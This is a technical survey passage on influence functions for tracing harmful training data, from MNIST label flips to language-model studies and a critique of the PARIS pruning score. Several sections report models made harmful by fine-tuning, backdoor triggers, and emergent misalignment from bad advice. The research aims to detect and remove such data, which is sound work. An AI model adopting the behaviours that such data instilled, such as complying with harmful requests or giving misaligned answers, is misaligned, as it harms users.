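Most recent experiments test whether a score finds wrong labels, which is easier to check than harm. Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli studied errors concentrated in one class in *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions* (2026). Such errors can occur when annotators systematically misjudge one group. They took handwritten 4s and 9s from MNIST and relabelled 20% of the 9s as 4s. Then they trained a small convolutional network, computed each training image's influence using only the diagonal of the Hessian, and averaged it over all misclassified test images.

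At one cutoff, the scores flagged almost 90% of the images with flipped labels and only 0.40% of the others. For one misclassified test image, the ten most harmful training images all had flipped labels. The setting was favourable because there were two classes and all the labelling errors went in the same direction, which made the flipped labels an obvious cause of the model's mistakes.

The scores worked less well on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays. Jørgensen and colleagues flipped 20% of the positive labels for fluid around the lungs to negative, trained a ResNet18, and computed influence using the final layer's Hessian. For one misclassified scan, three of the ten most harmful training scans had flipped labels. The researchers regard this as more than chance would produce, but the evidence is weak. Only positive labels were flipped, so the share of all scans with flipped labels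 was below a fifth, perhaps a tenth. Ten random scans would include at least three flipped ones about 7% of the time if the share were a tenth, and about a third of the time if it were a fifth. The average scores over all misclassified scans are better evidence. Flipped scans tended to score higher, though their scores overlapped with those of the other scans much more than on the digits.

Some of the correctly labelled scans in the top ten had odd patterns or artefacts. These scans may be harmful for reasons unrelated to their labels, or their scores may be wrong. Jørgensen and colleagues did not retrain without the top-ranked images, so their results don't show which explanation is correct.

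Ye, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Influence Functions with Flat Validation Minima*, obtained much better detection by changing the network before scoring. They noticed that influence scores became poor at finding wrong labels once a network had converged on noisy data, and they blamed sharp curvature in the validation loss. Their method tunes the trained network on a clean validation set, looking for a flat minimum, where the loss stays low even if the weights shift slightly. The score of a training example is then

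gᵀH_val⁻¹g,

where g is the gradient of the example's loss at the tuned weights and H_val is the Hessian of the validation loss.

They tested it on CIFAR-10N, a version of CIFAR-10 with human labelling errors. On the noisiest set of labels, the new score reached an AUC of 96.46%, where 50% is chance. The standard influence function computed with LiSSA reached 65.75%, and the best earlier method reached 93.28%. Nearly all the improvement came from using the curvature of the validation loss instead of its slope. With the slope, the tuned network gave AUCs of 42% or lower, because the slope is close to zero at a validation minimum, which makes the scores close to zero too.

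Like self-influence, this score can't be negative, as Ye and colleagues note, so its sign can't identify harmful examples. It is high for any example that conflicts with what the network learned from the clean data. That includes mislabelled examples, but also correctly labelled examples of a kind missing from the validation set, which is the kind Feldman and Zhang found worth keeping. The validation set here both trains the network and defines the scores, so testing whether removal helps requires separate data.

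### Baselines for a fair test

To show that a method finds harmful examples, researchers need to compare removing the examples it selects with removing the same number at random, because removing even arbitrary examples changes a model. Accuracy may fall because less data remains, and in ridge regression a fixed λ has a stronger effect when the training set is smaller. Repeating the random removal many times also shows how much the held-out loss varies by chance.

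Choosing examples by influence doesn't always beat choosing them at random. Heo and colleagues selected 5% of about 270,000 instruction examples to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B, a language model, for each of seven tasks. Random selection gave an average score of 63.00. Choosing the examples with the most helpful summed influence gave 57.31, and on school mathematics problems the score fell from 46.75 to 19.35. Adding the interaction term, which penalises examples whose effects overlap, raised the average to 66.85. The experiment selected helpful data instead of removing harmful data, but it tested the same assumption that a group's effect is the sum of its examples' individual scores.

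Ranking by training loss is a harder baseline to beat when the errors are wrong labels. It needs no validation set or Hessian, and a model that has not memorised its training set has a high loss on many wrongly labelled examples. Self-influence did better than this baseline in Koh and Liang's spam label test. For Ye and colleagues' method, the corresponding baseline would be each training example's loss under the tuned network, since much of the benefit may come from tuning on clean data.

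An experiment comparing rankings should remove the same number of examples under each one, refit the model in the same way and use the same untouched test set. Comparing losses example by example is best, because the difference between two models' losses on the same held-out example usually varies much less than the loss itself. The same standard applies to pruning experiments such as Camporeale's with space-weather data. If ranking by training loss gives the same improvement, the experiment supports removing badly fitted examples, but the held-out influence scores have added no benefit.

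## Harmful training data in language models, 2022 to 2026

A language model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, from a very large body of text. Developers then usually fine-tune it, or train it further, on a smaller set of examples, such as questions with good answers. Either stage can include examples that make the model worse. Fine-tuning sets are small enough for researchers to remove suspected harmful examples and retrain the model, but only some studies have done so. Others check whether the top-ranked training examples share a topic, a label or a fact with the model's output. This can show that the top-ranked examples are relevant, but a relevant example may be harmful, helpful or redundant.

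### Curvature at the scale of language models

A single layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 17 million weights, so its block of the Hessian has about 280 trillion entries. Methods for language models usually ignore the curvature between layers and simplify each layer's block.

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) did this with Kronecker factors. For one token, the gradient of a layer's weights is the outer product of two vectors, the layer's inputs a and the slopes s of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. If a and s were independent, the layer's curvature would be

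H_layer ≈ mean(aaᵀ) ⊗ mean(ssᵀ),

where ⊗ multiplies every entry of the first matrix by the whole of the second. The software then has to store and invert only two matrices of 17 million entries each. A refined version, EK-FAC, keeps the directions that this approximation gives and measures the curvature along each of them in another pass over the data. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, credit the 2023 work with the first use of influence functions on large language models. It found that surface features of the text drove the rankings more than meaning did, although more abstract links appeared in larger models.

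Another approach compresses the gradients. Multiplying a gradient by a random matrix can reduce it from millions of numbers to 256 while roughly preserving inner products. For two unrelated gradients of norm 1, the inner product typically changes from 0 to about 0.06 or -0.06. TrackStar compresses gradients first and then corrects for curvature using the second-moment matrix of the compressed gradients, which is much smaller than that of the full gradients.

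Kwon, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *DataInf*, avoided inverting a large matrix altogether. They started from a common approximation that replaces a layer's Hessian with the average of g_i g_iᵀ, where g_i is the gradient of training example i, and adds damping λ. Inverting this average is slow, but the Sherman–Morrison identity inverts each example's own matrix at once. DataInf therefore inverts first and averages afterwards:

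(1/n) Σ_i (g_i g_iᵀ + λI)⁻¹ = (1/λ)[I − (1/n) Σ_i g_i g_iᵀ/(λ + ‖g_i‖²)].

Averaging the separate inverses, as DataInf does, gives a different answer from inverting the average. With a single weight, gradients of 1 and 3, and λ = 1, the correct inverse is 1/(5 + 1) ≈ 0.17, but the average of the separate inverses is (1/2 + 1/10)/2 = 0.3. In a larger layer, DataInf subtracts an average matrix from the identity. The eigenvalues of that matrix add up to less than 1, so at most one direction can lose more than half its weight. DataInf can therefore correct for one direction that most gradients share, but otherwise it stays close to a plain gradient product.

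Kwon and colleagues proved a bound on DataInf's error, and the bound grows with the square of the number of weights in a layer. They recommend the method for low-rank adapters, which leave the original weights fixed and train a small addition to them. A rank-4 adapter for the layer above has 32,768 weights instead of 17 million. On a RoBERTa-large language model with adapters of rank 1, 2 and 4, DataInf's scores correlated better with the exact formula's scores than those of LiSSA or gradient products did, and the correlation generally fell as the rank rose. The exact formula in this comparison treats layers separately and includes damping, so the test measures the error from DataInf's shortcut, not agreement with retraining.

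### The dispute over layers

To save more computation, researchers often calculate influence from the last layer alone. In *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022) argued that the first layer works better for text. They attributed the last layer's weaker results to what they called the cancellation effect. For instance, every training example affects a bias weight, but these effects mostly cancel and the weight hardly changes. Each example still gets a large influence score through that weight, even though the weight contributed little to learning. Yeh and colleagues measured cancellation by dividing the summed sizes of the examples' gradients by the distance the weights moved.

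Researchers tested TracIn scores on a small convolutional network that sorts news articles by topic. For each test article, they removed the training examples scored as most helpful or most harmful, retrained the network, and recorded the change in its prediction for the correct class.

| Layer used for the scores | Similarity between examples' gradients | Cancellation ratio | Change after removing "helpful" examples | Change after removing "harmful" examples |
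|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (word embeddings) | 0.035 | 1,863 | −0.077 | +0.045 |
| Second | 0.075 | 2,019 | −0.075 | +0.022 |
| Third | 0.21 | 3,126 | +0.012 | +0.006 |
| Last | 0.23 | 2,966 | −0.016 | −0.032 |
| All | – | 2,368 | −0.065 | +0.046 |

Removing the examples identified as harmful using the last layer made the prediction worse. The recommended score uses the gradients of the word embeddings, the vectors that a model looks up for each word, and adds up their products over the words that two texts share. These gradients pass back through all the higher layers, so they also reflect context. Start and end markers occur in every text, so the score can link texts that have no other words in common. On three classification tasks with larger networks, this score did 4 to 10 times better than existing methods in the deletion test. The test retrains the model without a group of examples,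 so it can show that the group harmed a particular prediction.

In *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, written for ICLR 2026, Vitel and Chhabra (2025) asked which layers are best for identifying training examples that harm performance on a whole task. They used eight language-understanding tasks, with up to 4,500 training, 500 validation and 500 test examples each, and flipped 20% of the training labels at random. They fine-tuned adapters on four models, from RoBERTa-large (355 million weights) to Mistral 7B, and chose the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss.

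They then scored every training example with TracIn, DataInf and cosine similarity, which divides the gradient product by the lengths of both gradients. They computed each score separately for the embeddings, four groups of attention layers and the classification head. They removed the 30% of examples with the most harmful scores, retrained the model, and measured test accuracy. They repeated the procedure with ten random seeds.

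The cancellation ratio hardly predicted accuracy after filtering, with a rank correlation between −0.3 and 0.3 for every layer group reported. Vitel and Chhabra also constructed a case in which adding weights with high cancellation separates a wrongly labelled example from a clean one more clearly. This refutes any rule that such weights never help, but doesn't show how often they do.

To compare settings, they counted how often each one beat the others on the same task and seed. On Mistral, DataInf did best on layers 8 to 15, winning 71% of comparisons, and won 69% on layers 0 to 7. On RoBERTa-large, the best setting was DataInf on the last six attention layers, which won 70%. The embeddings were still the best layer for TracIn, the method originally tested, on RoBERTa-large, an older model, so the earlier finding partly held. In both papers, the classification head does badly when scores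 are averaged.

Averaging was part of the problem. Vitel and Chhabra tried two other ways to combine scores across layers and validation examples. Rank orders the training examples separately for each layer and validation example, then adds up their ranks. For each layer and validation example, Vote gives k votes to the training example that looks most harmful, k − 1 to the next, and so on down to zero. Both methods use only validation examples that the model classifies correctly.

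Suppose a training example has scores of −1, −1 and +5 on three validation examples, where negative means harmful. Its average score is +1, which means helpful, but two of the three votes are for harmful. Vote therefore depends more on how many predictions an example hurts than on the total change in loss, which may suit a test based on accuracy. With Vote, DataInf on Mistral's first eight layers won 84% of comparisons, and TracIn on the classification head rose from twelfth place to first. Vote usually made cosine scores worse. The best layer therefore depends on the model, the score and how scores are combined.

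On Llama-3.2 1B, no setting beat random removal, including those that discarded many wrong labels. The best setting and random removal both won 64% of comparisons. Wrongly labelled examples clustered at both ends of the ranking, so some were scored as very helpful. Measuring accuracy on unseen examples after retraining can establish harm, but the evidence here covers only groups chosen from data with random label errors. The researchers recorded the best test accuracy reached during each run, which makes every method look somewhat better than it would in use.

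### An early negative result

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) concluded that influence functions mostly do not work on these models. In their main test, they fine-tuned the chat models Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B on a mixture of ordinary examples and 20 harmful requests with harmful answers. This raised the share of harmful requests that Llama-2 fulfilled from 0.24% to 90.48%. For each harmful answer from the fine-tuned model, they checked whether the training example ranked most influential was one of the 20 harmful ones.

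| Score | Llama-2, half harmful | Llama-2, 8% harmful | Mistral, half harmful | Mistral, 8% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient product | 95.0% | 0.1% | 82.5% | 21.2% |
| LiSSA | 95.0% | 0.3% | 82.5% | 21.2% |
| DataInf | 92.5% | 7.3% | 92.5% | 10.0% |
| Similarity of internal representations | 97.5% | 97.7% | 100% | 96.0% |

A random choice would be right 8% of the time in the harder setting, so a success rate of 0.1% suggests that ordinary examples, perhaps a few with very large gradients, ranked first for nearly every request. Later studies often scale all gradients to the same length to prevent this.

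Similarity between the model's internal representations also worked best for matching a sentence to training sentences that express the same emotion, and for finding training examples with the same backdoor trigger, a phrase that switches on harmful behaviour. With five different triggers, influence methods chose a matching example 16% to 43% of the time, compared with at least 95% for similarity. Every method did well on simple arithmetic problems.

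These tests score each method against the examples' labels. Selecting an ordinary example counts as an error even if removing it would change the model's behaviour, and the 20 harmful examples may be so redundant that deleting any one has little effect. Similarity scores have an advantage because the task is to find similar examples. The tests show that the influence methods were poor at retrieving relevant data, which is a serious failure for anyone auditing a dataset, but they do not measure which examples did harm. Li and colleagues also retrained on the examples that each method selected for the emotion and grammar tasks, and similarity again did better. This is stronger evidence, though it concerns helpful data.

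They proposed three causes: errors in approximating the inverse Hessian, fine-tuning that has not clearly converged, and a mismatch between changes in weights and changes in behaviour. LiSSA and gradient products gave nearly identical scores, which supports the first cause, since the curvature correction evidently did very little. To support the third, they showed that harmless and harmful fine-tuning moved Llama-2's weights by the same distance, 0.13, although only harmful fine-tuning changed the model's safety. But an influence score also depends on the direction of the change, through the held-out gradient, so equal distances don't show that the score must fail. Vitel and Chhabra note that these tests averaged scores over all layers and suggest that a better choice of layers could improve the results.

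### Filtering bad advice and retraining

By 2026, several groups were testing scores by removing data and retraining. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B separately on three datasets of wrong or unsafe advice, about cars, careers and education, using 5,900 examples from each.

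They asked each fine-tuned model 44 questions ten times each and had another language model rate the answers from 0 to 9 for alignment with human values. Answers below 3 counted as misaligned. To calculate influence, they replaced the usual held-out loss with a weighted sum over the model's own answers. Good and bad answers to the same question had opposite signs, so features common to all the answers, such as being in English, cancelled out. They scored the training examples using either EK-FAC or cosine similarity between gradients, then retrained on each filtered dataset with 12 combinations of starting weights and data order.

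The model trained on all the career advice gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. Removing a random 20% of the examples barely changed this rate. Removing the 20% with the highest influence lowered it to about 40%, and removing the 20% with the lowest influence raised it to almost 55%. The scores also separated examples in the middle of the ranking. When Paulo and colleagues divided the ranked data into ten equal parts and trained a model on each, misalignment generally fell from the most influential part to the least. Compared with a model trained on a random tenth of the data, the rate was about 20 percentage points higher for the top part and about 20 points lower for the bottom part.

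Because the experiment deleted examples and retrained the model, it is evidence that the data harmed a stated behaviour. It also shows how much an example's harm depends on the rest of the data. Removing the lowest-scoring examples as a group increased misalignment, so they were helpful by the deletion definition. But they were still bad advice, and a model trained only on them also became misaligned. They did less damage than the other bad advice and may have diluted its effect.

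Part of the difference may come from how well the examples teach bad advice in general. A model trained on the least influential 20% gave bad advice within the training topic just under 80% of the time, compared with about 95% for the full dataset. The evaluation questions were also used to compute the scores, which risks the selection error described earlier. That error probably doesn't explain the result, because scores based on half of the questions gave the same pattern on the full set, and scores based on one type of question worked reasonably well on others.

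As a baseline, Paulo and colleagues ranked the examples with WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful text. Removing the examples it rated most harmful did not significantly change misalignment, and removing those it rated least harmful raised the misalignment rate only to about 47%. Every example was bad advice, so WildGuard had little to distinguish. On a mixture of half good and half bad advice, it identified the bad half almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998 compared with 0.9171 for EK-FAC. Yet filtering by EK-FAC controlled misalignment at least as well as filtering by WildGuard.

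The most influential examples differed between models. Paulo and colleagues repeated the scoring on ten models from the Qwen and Llama families. On the car advice dataset, the rank correlation between two models' scores was mostly 0.3 to 0.6, but on the other two datasets it was sometimes negative. Two training runs of the same model gave correlations of 0.75 to 0.85, so randomness in training explains only part of the disagreement. Models in the same family showed no clear tendency to have more similar scores. Filtering OLMo's training data with another model's scores generally had a smaller effect than filtering it with OLMo's own.

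The researchers could not identify what the influential examples had in common. They had a language model rate each example for wrongness, potential harm, the user's vulnerability, subtlety and confidence. Overconfident and clearly wrong advice tended to have more influence, but the correlations were only moderate, and choosing data by these ratings changed misalignment less than choosing it by influence. An example's length and training loss were weak predictors of its influence. Without a known common property, an analyst can't write a rule for keeping such data out of a new dataset and has to compute influence scores again for each model.

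### Influence on a concept

A score based on the loss of one test answer covers every word in it, including those unrelated to the behaviour of interest. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replaced this loss with a measure of the behaviour itself. Researchers can often find a direction v in a model's activations, the numbers that a layer passes on, that tracks a trait such as "evil" or sycophancy. The activation of the concept on a test input x is vᵀa(x), where a(x) is the layer's activation vector. Concept Influence puts the gradient of this quantity in place of the held-out loss gradient:

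∇(vᵀa(x))ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L_j.

For one violent answer that also mentioned identity checks and free-speech law, ordinary influence pointed to training data about legal terms, tax relief and cooking, while Concept Influence pointed to data about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

Kowal and colleagues tested Concept Influence on four datasets, in which half the examples were ordinary and the other half contained extreme opinions, insecure code, wrong medical advice or faulty school mathematics. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B, removed either the highest-scoring or the lowest-scoring examples, and retrained. A language model rated how evil the answers were on a scale from 0 to 100. On all four datasets, the difference in ratings between removing the highest-scoring and the lowest-scoring examples was larger with Concept Influence than with ordinary influence. With insecure code, a model trained on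 the whole dataset scored about 1, and one trained on only the most influential examples scored about ten times as high.

Kowal and colleagues also derived faster scores by replacing the Hessian H with the identity and dropping the terms that link activations to weights. This leaves the alignment between v and the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activations. Projection Difference approximates this gradient with the difference between the activations for the training answer and those for the model's own current answer, while Vector Filter uses only the activations for the training answer. Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,170 seconds with Concept Influence (excluding the time to estimate the inverse Hessian), 142 with Projection Difference and 57 with Vector Filter. Kowal and colleagues call the faster scores first-order approximations, but nothing bounds the error from the dropped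 terms. Vector Filter sometimes failed entirely on the mathematics data, which was least like the evaluation questions.

Vector Filter, the fastest scoring method, did best on real data. Fine-tuning Qwen2 7B on OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by people, raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% of examples that Vector Filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score, with an evil score of 0.8. Because the model was retrained on the filtered data, this result again tests whether the removed examples caused harm, but only for the trait that the judge measures, and the differences are small on a 100-point scale. Removing most of the data also didn't reduce the model's ability, as it would have in a dataset where every example was needed.

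### Behaviours that filtering does not remove

Some behaviours do not come from a small part of the fine-tuning data. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (July 2026), Rosser and Lee studied seven behaviours that appear when OLMo 3 7B becomes an assistant, including using a lot of bold text, presenting both sides of a question, telling users their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. They fine-tuned adapters on 25,000 examples and scored them with EK-FAC, activations, a probe (a simple classifier trained on activations) and a language-model judge. Then they removed the highest-scoring 10% or 25% of examples and retrained.

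For every behaviour except refusal, removing the top-ranked examples worked no better than removing examples at random. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained phrases like "your feelings are valid", but removing the top 10% did not make the model use such phrases less. Training on coding problems alone also produced most of the behaviours, though it did not increase refusals. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned to act as an assistant in an earlier stage of training, and that almost any fine-tuning data brings this out. In that case, each example can be influential on its own but redundant among thousands of others.

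Filtering the training data by the same scores could remove a behaviour with a known source. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations and used each method to choose half of the 12,000 for removal.

| Method | Share of the bad advice removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | – | 18.7% |
| Random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
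| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Activations | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 97.3% | 0.0% |

EK-FAC removed more of the bad advice than the activation score but left twice as much misalignment. The judge did best because anyone reading the examples could tell the two sources apart. In the bad-advice study, where all the examples were bad, reading them helped much less. An influence score is therefore most useful when the harmful examples look like the rest, and a judge is the natural first choice when they look different.

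### Deleting, reweighting and rewriting

Influence functions estimate the effect of changing a training example's weight, but an analyst could change its content instead. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the two changes on the same examples. They studied abstention, meaning declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They used EK-FAC to estimate how each fine-tuning example affected the probability of suitable refusals on 300 held-out questions, then selected the 2.5% predicted to help most and the 2.5% predicted to harm most. In one "harmful" example, the question was whether two pieces of music were similar "or not something you know", and the answer confidently compared them.

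They then deleted the selected examples, doubled their weight, or rewrote only their answers, and retrained from the same base model with the data in the same order. On four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, deletion and doubling had weak, unstable effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Other example weights did not produce a consistent pattern either. Rewriting the answers as abstentions made the models abstain more, and rewriting them to give an answer made the models abstain less. Both effects were much larger than those of rewriting random examples.

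Ridge regression offers a partial explanation. If the readout already fits an example exactly, deleting it changes nothing, but relabelling it can still change a held-out prediction, because rewriting can introduce a large error signal where the original had almost none. An example can therefore be a good place to intervene even if its original content did no damage.

A second experiment used OLMo2 7B and refusals of dangerous requests. The table gives the model's score on adversarial harmful prompts, where higher means safer. The score without any change was 0.792.

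| Change to the selected examples | Predicted harmful | Predicted helpful | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.784 | 0.784 | 0.763 |
| Double the weight | 0.784 | 0.779 | 0.793 |
| Rewrite to refuse | 0.831 | 0.880 | 0.795 |
| Rewrite to comply | 0.471 | 0.334 | 0.346 |

Selecting examples by influence clearly helped when the rewritten answers were refusals. When the rewritten answers complied, random examples did about as much damage as those predicted to be helpful and more than those predicted to be harmful. After Luo and colleagues rewrote the "helpful" set to refuse, the model also refused more safe questions. Its score on XSTest, which tests whether a model answers safe questions that sound dangerous, fell from 0.516 to 0.252.

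Only the deletion rows test whether the original examples were harmful. Deleting the "harmful" set did not improve safety, so these rows give no evidence of harm. Luo and colleagues describe the examples as "supposedly harmful". The rewriting results show that the scores found questions related to the target behaviour, where new answers have an unusually strong effect. This is useful for repairing a model but is not evidence that the original data damaged it.

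### Removing a property from the corpus

Most of the studies above concern fine-tuning. Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence functions on pretraining, the first and much larger stage. They trained GPT-2-type models on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens, removed every sentence that their filters linked to a chosen property, and trained again on the rest. They kept only the test questions that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong, because the removed sentences had probably taught the answers to these. They then checked how many of the ten training sentences ranked most influential for each question had the property.

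They studied facts, such as which country a city is in, and four points of grammar, which they tested with pairs of sentences that differ only in whether they are correct. They ranked a sample of five million sentences by their influence on the correct version minus their influence on the incorrect one. The three influence scores were gradient similarity, TrackStar and K-FAC, the Kronecker approximation without the refinement in EK-FAC. The baseline was BM25, a standard keyword search. The table gives the highest share that any influence score reached in the largest models.

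| Property | Correct and incorrect example | Share of top ten with the property | Keyword search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | There are few cars / There are all cars | 86% | Lower |
| Word order in questions | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | At most 51% | About the same |
| Words that need a negative | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | At most 51% | Lower |
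| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, mixed public-domain and openly licensed texts | – | 35% | Lower |
| Facts, Wikipedia | – | 26% | Lower |

K-FAC did best on grammar, TrackStar did best on facts, and gradient similarity was the weakest throughout. Keyword search was perfect on reflexive pronouns because the two sentences in each pair differ only in the word to search for. For reflexives and for words that need a negative, the scores also required the incorrect sentence as a contrast, and an analyst investigating a real output may not have one.

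Many of the other top-ranked sentences were still related to the question. For "the boy hurt himself", "the boy hurt his knee" may also teach the model that the pronoun should match the noun. For facts, the top-ranked sentences were less closely related. In the Wikipedia model, 66% of K-FAC's top ten mentioned only one of the two names in the fact, such as Paris without France, and only 19% mentioned both. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to scaling all gradients to the same length, which stops large gradients from dominating but gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

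Even removing the sentences only lowered accuracy on facts with enough support in the corpus from 18.8% to 15.1% in one model and from 20.5% to 17.3% in the other. The researchers could therefore trace just 52 and 261 facts to the removed sentences. They also used one architecture and one random seed for each model.

This design gives better evidence of relevance than the labels in the 2024 tests, because retraining confirms that the removed group mattered. It doesn't test harm, because the properties are things a model should learn, and removing the sentences that teach them makes the model worse. Sindlinger and colleagues also did not retrain without the ten sentences that each score selected. A test of harm would need to start from an error the model makes, retrain without the sentences blamed for it, and check whether the model stops making that error without losing accuracy elsewhere.

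## Representer influence matrices for ridge readouts, December 2025 to August 2026

Researchers can only approximate deletion effects for language models, because the models are too large for exact computation. A ridge readout on frozen features has an exact formula for these effects that needs little computation. Two recent studies in space science used such readouts, one to prune a training set and the other to trace predictions back to training examples. Both use the word "representer", but for different matrices, and neither matrix contains deletion effects.

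### How PARIS prunes a training set

A network that minimises average error learns mainly from common cases and may predict rare ones badly. This problem is called imbalanced regression, and it matters most when the rare cases are the dangerous ones. Some remedies give rare cases more weight in the loss, and others add synthetic copies of them. PARIS, which Camporeale posted in December 2025, removes training examples instead. The algorithm has seven steps:

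1. Train a network on the current training set, and take the outputs of its last hidden layer as the features of the training and held-out examples.
2. Freeze the features and fit a ridge readout, which gives the weights w and the dual coefficients α.
3. Build the representer influence matrix S, with entries S_vk = α_k φ_vᵀφ_k.
4. Find the held-out example v with the largest squared residual, r_v².
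5. Give each training example k the score 2r_vS_vk + S_vk².
6. Remove the training example with the lowest score, update w, α and S, and go back to step 4.
7. After removing a set fraction of the examples, go back to step 1 and retrain the network. Stop when a set share of the original data is gone.

Freezing the features between retrainings is an approximation, and Camporeale relies on the periodic retraining to correct the error that builds up.

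The program saves work between removals in two ways. It stores the Cholesky factor of A, a triangular matrix L with LLᵀ = A, and updates it after each removal in about p² operations, where p is the number of features. It also stores the inner products φ_vᵀφ_k, which stay the same while the features are frozen, so it can rebuild S by multiplying each column by its new coefficient.

PARIS also needs a value for λ. The final weights of an ordinary network do not come from a ridge fit, so Camporeale estimates the λ that would come closest to producing them:

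λ = wᵀ(Φᵀy − ΦᵀΦw)/‖w‖².

In the running example, with w = 1/3, this gives (5 − 14/3)/(1/3) = 1, the λ that produced those weights. If the estimate is zero, negative or unstable, the program uses 10⁻⁵.

With frozen features, λ can be chosen by cross-validation without retraining the network, although Camporeale rules out cross-validation because it would mean retraining many times. Charlie Frogner's lecture slides *Regularized Least Squares* (2011), adapted mostly from Rifkin's, show how one eigendecomposition of the kernel matrix gives the readout and its leave-one-out error for many values of λ with little extra computation. Rifkin and Lippert (2007), in *Notes on Regularized Least Squares*, which Camporeale cites, likewise say that searching for λ takes almost no extra computation after one fit. However, leave-one-out error selects the readout that predicts best, while Camporeale wants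 one that resembles the network.

### What the pruning score measures

The score comes from a short calculation. The prediction on v is the sum of row v of S, and Camporeale treats removing training example k as "equivalent to setting the k-th column of S to zero". That would lower the prediction by S_vk and change the residual to r_v + S_vk, so the squared loss would change by

(r_v + S_vk)² − r_v² = 2r_vS_vk + S_vk².

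Camporeale calls this the exact change in validation loss, which it is if all the other coefficients stay fixed. But refitting without example k changes them, and PARIS itself recomputes them after every removal, so the updated prediction usually differs from the one used to compute the score.

The running example shows how large the difference can be. It has three training pairs, λ = 1 and the held-out pair (2, 2). The readout predicts 2/3 for the held-out pair, so r_v = 4/3.

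| Training pair | Representer value | PARIS score | Exact change in squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.33 | +5.33 | +0.26 |
| (2, 2) | 5.33 | +42.67 | +1.53 |
| (3, 0), mislabelled | −6.00 | +20.00 | −1.67 |

The score has the wrong sign for the mislabelled pair. Camporeale explains that a negative score marks a harmful example, but every score here is positive. PARIS still removes the lowest-scoring example, so it would remove the correct pair (1, 1) first, raising the loss from 1.78 to 2.04. Removing the mislabelled pair would lower the loss to 0.11.

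Because the score equals (r_v + S_vk)² − r_v², it is lowest when S_vk = −r_v. PARIS therefore removes the training example whose representer value is closest to −r_v, which is −1.33 here. The value for (1, 1) is 2.67 away from this target, and that for the mislabelled pair is 4.67 away. PARIS can keep an example that pulls the prediction strongly in the wrong direction because its representer value is too large.

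How often this happens depends on λ. Representer values contain residuals divided by λ, so they become very large when the penalty is weak. At λ = 0.01, the mislabelled pair has a score of about +411,000, although removing it would lower the loss by 1.65. When the values are this much larger than the held-out error, the ones closest to −r_v are those near zero. PARIS then removes examples that the readout already fits well, or whose features are nearly orthogonal to those of v.

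With a strong penalty, the representer values are small, so the squared term hardly matters and PARIS removes the example that pulls the prediction furthest from its label. In the running example, the mislabelled pair's score becomes negative once λ exceeds about 2. At λ = 100 the score is −0.030, close to the true change of −0.029.

Camporeale reports that the estimated λ was stable during pruning but does not give its value, so it is unclear which of these behaviours dominated. A final layer that has minimised its training error without a penalty would give an estimate near zero, but stopping training early could give a larger one.

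Yeh and colleagues noticed in 2018 that representer values are generally larger than influence scores, and suggested that the size of the neurons' activations was the reason. In a ridge readout, representer values are also larger because they leave out the curvature from the training data. This matters more for PARIS than for a method that only ranks examples by representer value, because PARIS squares the values and compares them with a real prediction error.

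Descriptions of the method vary. In the poster abstract *Forecasting rare and extreme events with machine learning*, Camporeale again called the change in validation loss exact. In an abstract for a May 2026 conference, Camporeale referred to the change without calling it exact, and the conclusion of the original paper describes the score as an estimator.

### Which coefficients the program used

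The printed algorithm also wrongly sets α to the fitted values Φw instead of (y − Φw)/λ, and then uses the resulting S to compute the held-out residuals too. In the running example, the fitted values are 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and the row of S adds up to 9.33 instead of the correct prediction of 0.67.

A training label affects the printed algorithm's coefficients only through w, so they can't show how well the readout fits an example. Here the three scores become −9.3, −32 and −52, and the algorithm happens to remove the mislabelled third pair first. It would also remove that pair first if it had its correct label, (3, 3), even though this would make the held-out prediction worse.

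According to the paper, the implementation computes α with a separate conjugate-gradient solver, which would give the ridge coefficients. The reported results also make this more likely. The experiment's targets are mostly negative, and the strongest storms have the most negative values. Unless the program rescaled the targets first, using fitted values as coefficients would have made it remove the hours with the strongest predicted storms. That would probably have made forecasts of extreme storms worse, but they improved. The paper gives a source for the data but no link to the code, so readers can't check whether the program used the coefficients or the fitted values.

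### An exact score at a similar cost

Let e_k = r_k/(1 − h_k) be the leave-one-out residual of training example k. Removing k and refitting the readout changes the squared loss on v by

2r_vM_vk e_k + (M_vk e_k)².

This is PARIS's score with M_vk e_k in place of S_vk. For the mislabelled pair, M_vk e_k = 0.4 × (−2.5) = −1, which gives the true change of −1.67.

PARIS already stores everything needed to compute this score. Two quick solves with the Cholesky factor give A⁻¹φ_v, and one pass over the training features then gives every cross-leverage. Removing example j raises the leverage of example k by M_kj²/(1 − h_j), so the leverages need only a small update after each removal.

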